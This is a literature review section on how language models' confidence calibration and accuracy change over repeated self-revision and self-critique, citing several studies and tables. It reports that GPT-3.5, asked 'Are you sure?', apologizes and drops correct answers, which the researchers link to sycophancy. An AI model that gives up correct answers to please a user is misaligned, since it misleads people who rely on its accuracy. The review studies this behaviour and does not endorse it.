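A language model can also go through many rounds of self-improvement without any training. It answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, then answers again with the earlier answer and the feedback in its prompt. If $M$ is the model, $q$ the question, $a_t$ the answer after $t$ revisions and $f_t$ the feedback on it, then

$$f_t = M(q, a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = M(q, a_t, f_t)$$

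Only the prompt changes between revisions, not the weights, so after the conversation ends the model is the same as it was at round 0. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that models become steadily more overconfident as they revise. The models in their experiments never learn from the revised answers, so this result isn't evidence about repeated self-training.

### Two models revising exam answers

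Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, and the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. In the basic version, the model revised its answers directly. In two other versions, it first wrote up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning, which stayed in the prompt for every revision.

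Although the name of their "tuning-based" version suggests self-training, they fine-tuned each model on a dataset that other researchers had built to teach small models to correct themselves. They then prompted the fine-tuned model to revise its answers, as they did with the others. Its weights changed only once, before the first revision, so this version doesn't test successive generations either.

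The paper plots accuracy and ECE without listing the values. The table describes the curves.

| Method | Llama-2 | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | Accuracy falls and ends lowest; highest ECE | Accuracy dips, then improves; high ECE |
| Up to 128 tokens of reasoning | Moderate gain in accuracy; lower ECE | Conflicting accounts of accuracy; high ECE |
| Up to 512 tokens of reasoning | Highest accuracy, with a late drop; lower ECE | Conflicting accounts of accuracy; high ECE |
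| Fine-tuning, then direct revision | Higher accuracy and lower ECE than direct revision | Lowest accuracy; one of the highest ECEs |

Huang and colleagues first say that longer reasoning gave the DeepSeek model its highest accuracy, but later say that direct revision was more accurate than either length of reasoning. They attribute Llama-2's late drop to its 4,096-token context limit, which the growing conversation eventually reached. Retraining can avoid this problem because each round can start with a fresh prompt.

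Fine-tuning improved calibration for Llama-2 and worsened it for the DeepSeek model. The researchers suspect that the dataset suited the weaker Llama-2 but conflicted with how the stronger DeepSeek model had learned to reason. The comparison shows the effect of one round of training on outside data.

Plots of accuracy at each level of confidence provide some of the evidence for growing overconfidence. Between the first and fifth rounds, the DeepSeek model's high-confidence answers became less accurate. Llama-2 was already overconfident at the top of the range in the first round, and was more overconfident there by the fifth. Some of the other changes look like noise. For example, the DeepSeek curve dips at confidences between 0.2 and 0.3, but few answers can fall in that range, because the leading option always has at least 0.25 if the probabilities of four options add up to 1.

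The claim that ECE rises continuously fits the DeepSeek model less well, because its ECE started high and stayed high. Llama-2's ECE was lower and never exceeded 0.7. An ECE of 0.7 is still extreme, because if it came from overconfidence, at least 70% of the answers would have to be wrong, and random guessing among four options gets 75% wrong. The ECE curves also don't show whether confidence rose. Llama-2 became less accurate under direct revision, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

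### When to recalibrate

Huang and colleagues then added temperature scaling to direct revision, using a small auxiliary network to predict a suitable temperature for each task. They compared three schedules.

| Calibration | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first revision | Relatively high | Steady improvement for the DeepSeek model |
| After every revision | Relatively high | Highest for Llama-2, but still falling |
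| Once, after the last revision | Lowest | Fluctuates in later rounds for the DeepSeek model |

The paper's abstract recommends calibrating after every revision, but the introduction, results and conclusion all favour calibrating once at the end. The results section deserves more weight because it describes the measured curves.

An early calibration can become inaccurate as a model revises its answers. Suppose a model chooses between two options with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers the confidence to 0.70. If several revisions raise the uncorrected confidence to 0.97 and lower accuracy to 0.65, the old temperature gives a confidence of 0.79, which is 0.14 too high. A new temperature of about 5.6 would remove the gap.

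This explains why late calibration beats early calibration, but not why calibrating Llama-2 before the first revision gave a substantially higher ECE than never calibrating. In the example, even the old temperature is much better than none, since the uncorrected gap is 0.32. Calibrating Llama-2 after every revision also gave a substantially higher ECE than never calibrating, although the last step should correct the final answers as well as a single calibration at the end.

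The most likely explanation is that calibration changed the later answers as well as the reported confidence. A different temperature changes which words the model samples, and so the feedback it reads in the next revision. The paper's formulas pass the calibrated answer to the next revision, though they don't show how. Changed answers would also explain why accuracy differed between the schedules, since temperature scaling alone can't change which option is most probable.

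The experiment doesn't show that frequent recalibration is itself harmful. In actual retraining, Sumit and colleagues fitted a new temperature without new labels and used it only to correct the measured confidence, so it could not disrupt the training loop.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

An earlier experiment reports enough data to separate lost accuracy from rising confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model chose from several options, and the researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the answer token. They then repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" until the model had answered each question ten times.

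Accuracy fell from about 70% to 45% after the first such question and stayed there. ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.30. Krishna and colleagues describe the model as consistently overconfident. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence was about 0.87 (0.70 + 0.17) at first and 0.75 (0.45 + 0.30) afterwards. The model became more overconfident even though its confidence fell, because its accuracy fell about twice as much.

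Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, offer a formula that helps explain why accuracy dropped once and then levelled off. Let $k$ be the probability that a revision keeps a correct answer and $r$ the probability that it repairs a wrong one. They call $k$ the "confidence level", although it is not a confidence in the usual sense. If accuracy after $t$ revisions is $A_t$, then

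$$A_{t+1} = kA_t + r(1 - A_t)$$

If $k$ and $r$ stay constant, the solution is

$$A_t = A_\infty - (k-r)^t(A_\infty - A_0), \qquad A_\infty = \frac{r}{1-k+r}$$

The limit $A_\infty$ doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues estimated the quantities from a single revision and found that the formula closely matched accuracy over five revisions, across eight models and eight datasets.

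The formula can also be applied to GPT-3.5. About 32.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 12.5% from wrong to right. With a starting accuracy of 70%, that gives $k = 37.5/70 = 0.54$ and $r = 12.5/30 = 0.42$. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 50% after one revision and 47.6% after two, with a limit of 47.3%, close to the observed 45%. At the limit, about 22% of the answers would still change in each direction at every revision, even though accuracy would be stable. The match is only approximate, partly because the formula assumes that the model sees just its latest answer, whereas GPT-3.5 saw all the earlier ones.

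Retraining gives less reason to expect such a limit, because each new model has its own $k$ and $r$.

The decline also depended on the wording of the follow-up prompt. Krishna and colleagues tried two others, one that only repeated the question and one that also asked for further relevant facts.

| Follow-up prompt | Answers that begin with an apology | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 100% | about 70% → 45% |
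| The question again | 44% | 69.1% → 74.2% |
| The question and a request for more facts | 0% | 68.7% → 73.7% |

ECE changed much less between revisions with the reworded prompts. The researchers blame the apologies, which they connect with sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. An apology commits the model to a new answer even if the old one was right. The table only partly supports this, because accuracy improved as much when 44% of answers contained apologies as when none did. But the model and the questions were the same in all three cases, so repetition alone can't have caused the damage. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) cites the study as evidence that unguided iteration worsens calibration. That is fair for "Are you sure?", but repeating the question is also unguided and did not cause the same harm.

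### Opposite trends in different models

A model's stated confidence can rise or fall as it repeatedly revises its answers. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked four models to criticise and revise both their answers and their stated confidence five times. Llama's confidence fell consistently, Qwen's rose, and that of two models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model mostly stayed level. Zong and colleagues contrast this with earlier reports of growing confidence, and suggest that repeated self-critique amplifies each model's existing tendencies.

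Self-critique did not notably improve accuracy. On factual questions, average ECE rose and AUROC fell, while both metrics improved slightly in mathematics. The models' calibration on factual questions could therefore worsen without their confidence all moving in the same direction.

Fine-tuning the model on critiques from another model, GPT-4o, worked better. For 2,000 questions, GPT-4o compared the model's reasoning with a reference solution and critiqued the model's stated confidence. The next table gives the ECE of Qwen-2.5-7B on three datasets.

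| Dataset | Before | Self-critique | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComparisonQA (facts) | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| StrategyQA (facts and reasoning) | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
| MATH-Perturb (mathematics) | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |

The gains were modest, and the model remained badly calibrated in mathematics. Both the reference solutions and GPT-4o gave it information that it lacks when it criticises itself.

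### Carrying examples forward

A model's prompt for new questions can also include its answers to earlier ones, which is closer to self-training. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B over four rounds of geometry problems with diagrams. One version of the loop carried forward the examples in which the model had been most confident, and the other carried forward those it had answered correctly. These are prompt-based counterparts of a confidence filter and a correctness filter.

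The choice made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy, calibration or confidence in wrong answers. The difference between the two models was much larger: their accuracies were nearly identical, but mean confidence in wrong answers was 0.70 for Claude Haiku and 0.94 for Pixtral. Carrying forward correct examples never reduced this confidence, perhaps because correct examples don't show the model what its mistakes look like. Yeom and colleagues blame the same omission for overconfidence in STaR.

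The difference between the models affects whether confidence can be used to choose which questions to answer. *Cheap When Confident*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.80 when it answered only the 60% of questions on which it was most confident, and to 0.86 at 40%. Pixtral gave 63% of its answers the same top confidence, so no threshold could separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones.

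The sample was only 40 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. With accuracy near 0.68, the standard error is about seven points. Each model's confidence in wrong answers is estimated from about 13 mistakes. An effect as small as the +0.046 drift that Sumit and colleagues measured with their confidence filter could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small. The null result therefore doesn't show that the choice of examples is harmless in a prompt, let alone in training.

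According to the study, its result differs from what happens in reinforcement learning, where rewarding confidence increases overconfidence but rewarding correct answers does not. The claim about correct answers is doubtful, because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found severe overconfidence after training that rewarded correct answers.

### Revised answers as training data

Revision affects retraining if the revised answers become the next model's training data. With the accuracies from the TruthfulQA experiment, asking "Are you sure?" before training would lower the share of correct targets from about 70% to 45%, while repeating the question would raise it to about 74%. A developer could measure this effect on a small labelled set before training.

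The retrained model's confidence is harder to predict because it would also depend on the number of training passes and on whether the data included one revision per question or several.

Confidence measured during revision is a poor substitute for a test after training, because the model's earlier answers are still in the prompt, and Kim and Kang's results show how strongly preceding text affects measured confidence. A model may therefore assign a high probability to an answer already in its prompt, yet be no more confident in that answer when given the question alone. Huang and colleagues' experiment would become a test of self-training if the model were fine-tuned on its revised answers, the new model then revised its own answers, and confidence were measured on unseen questions after each round with the same plain prompt.
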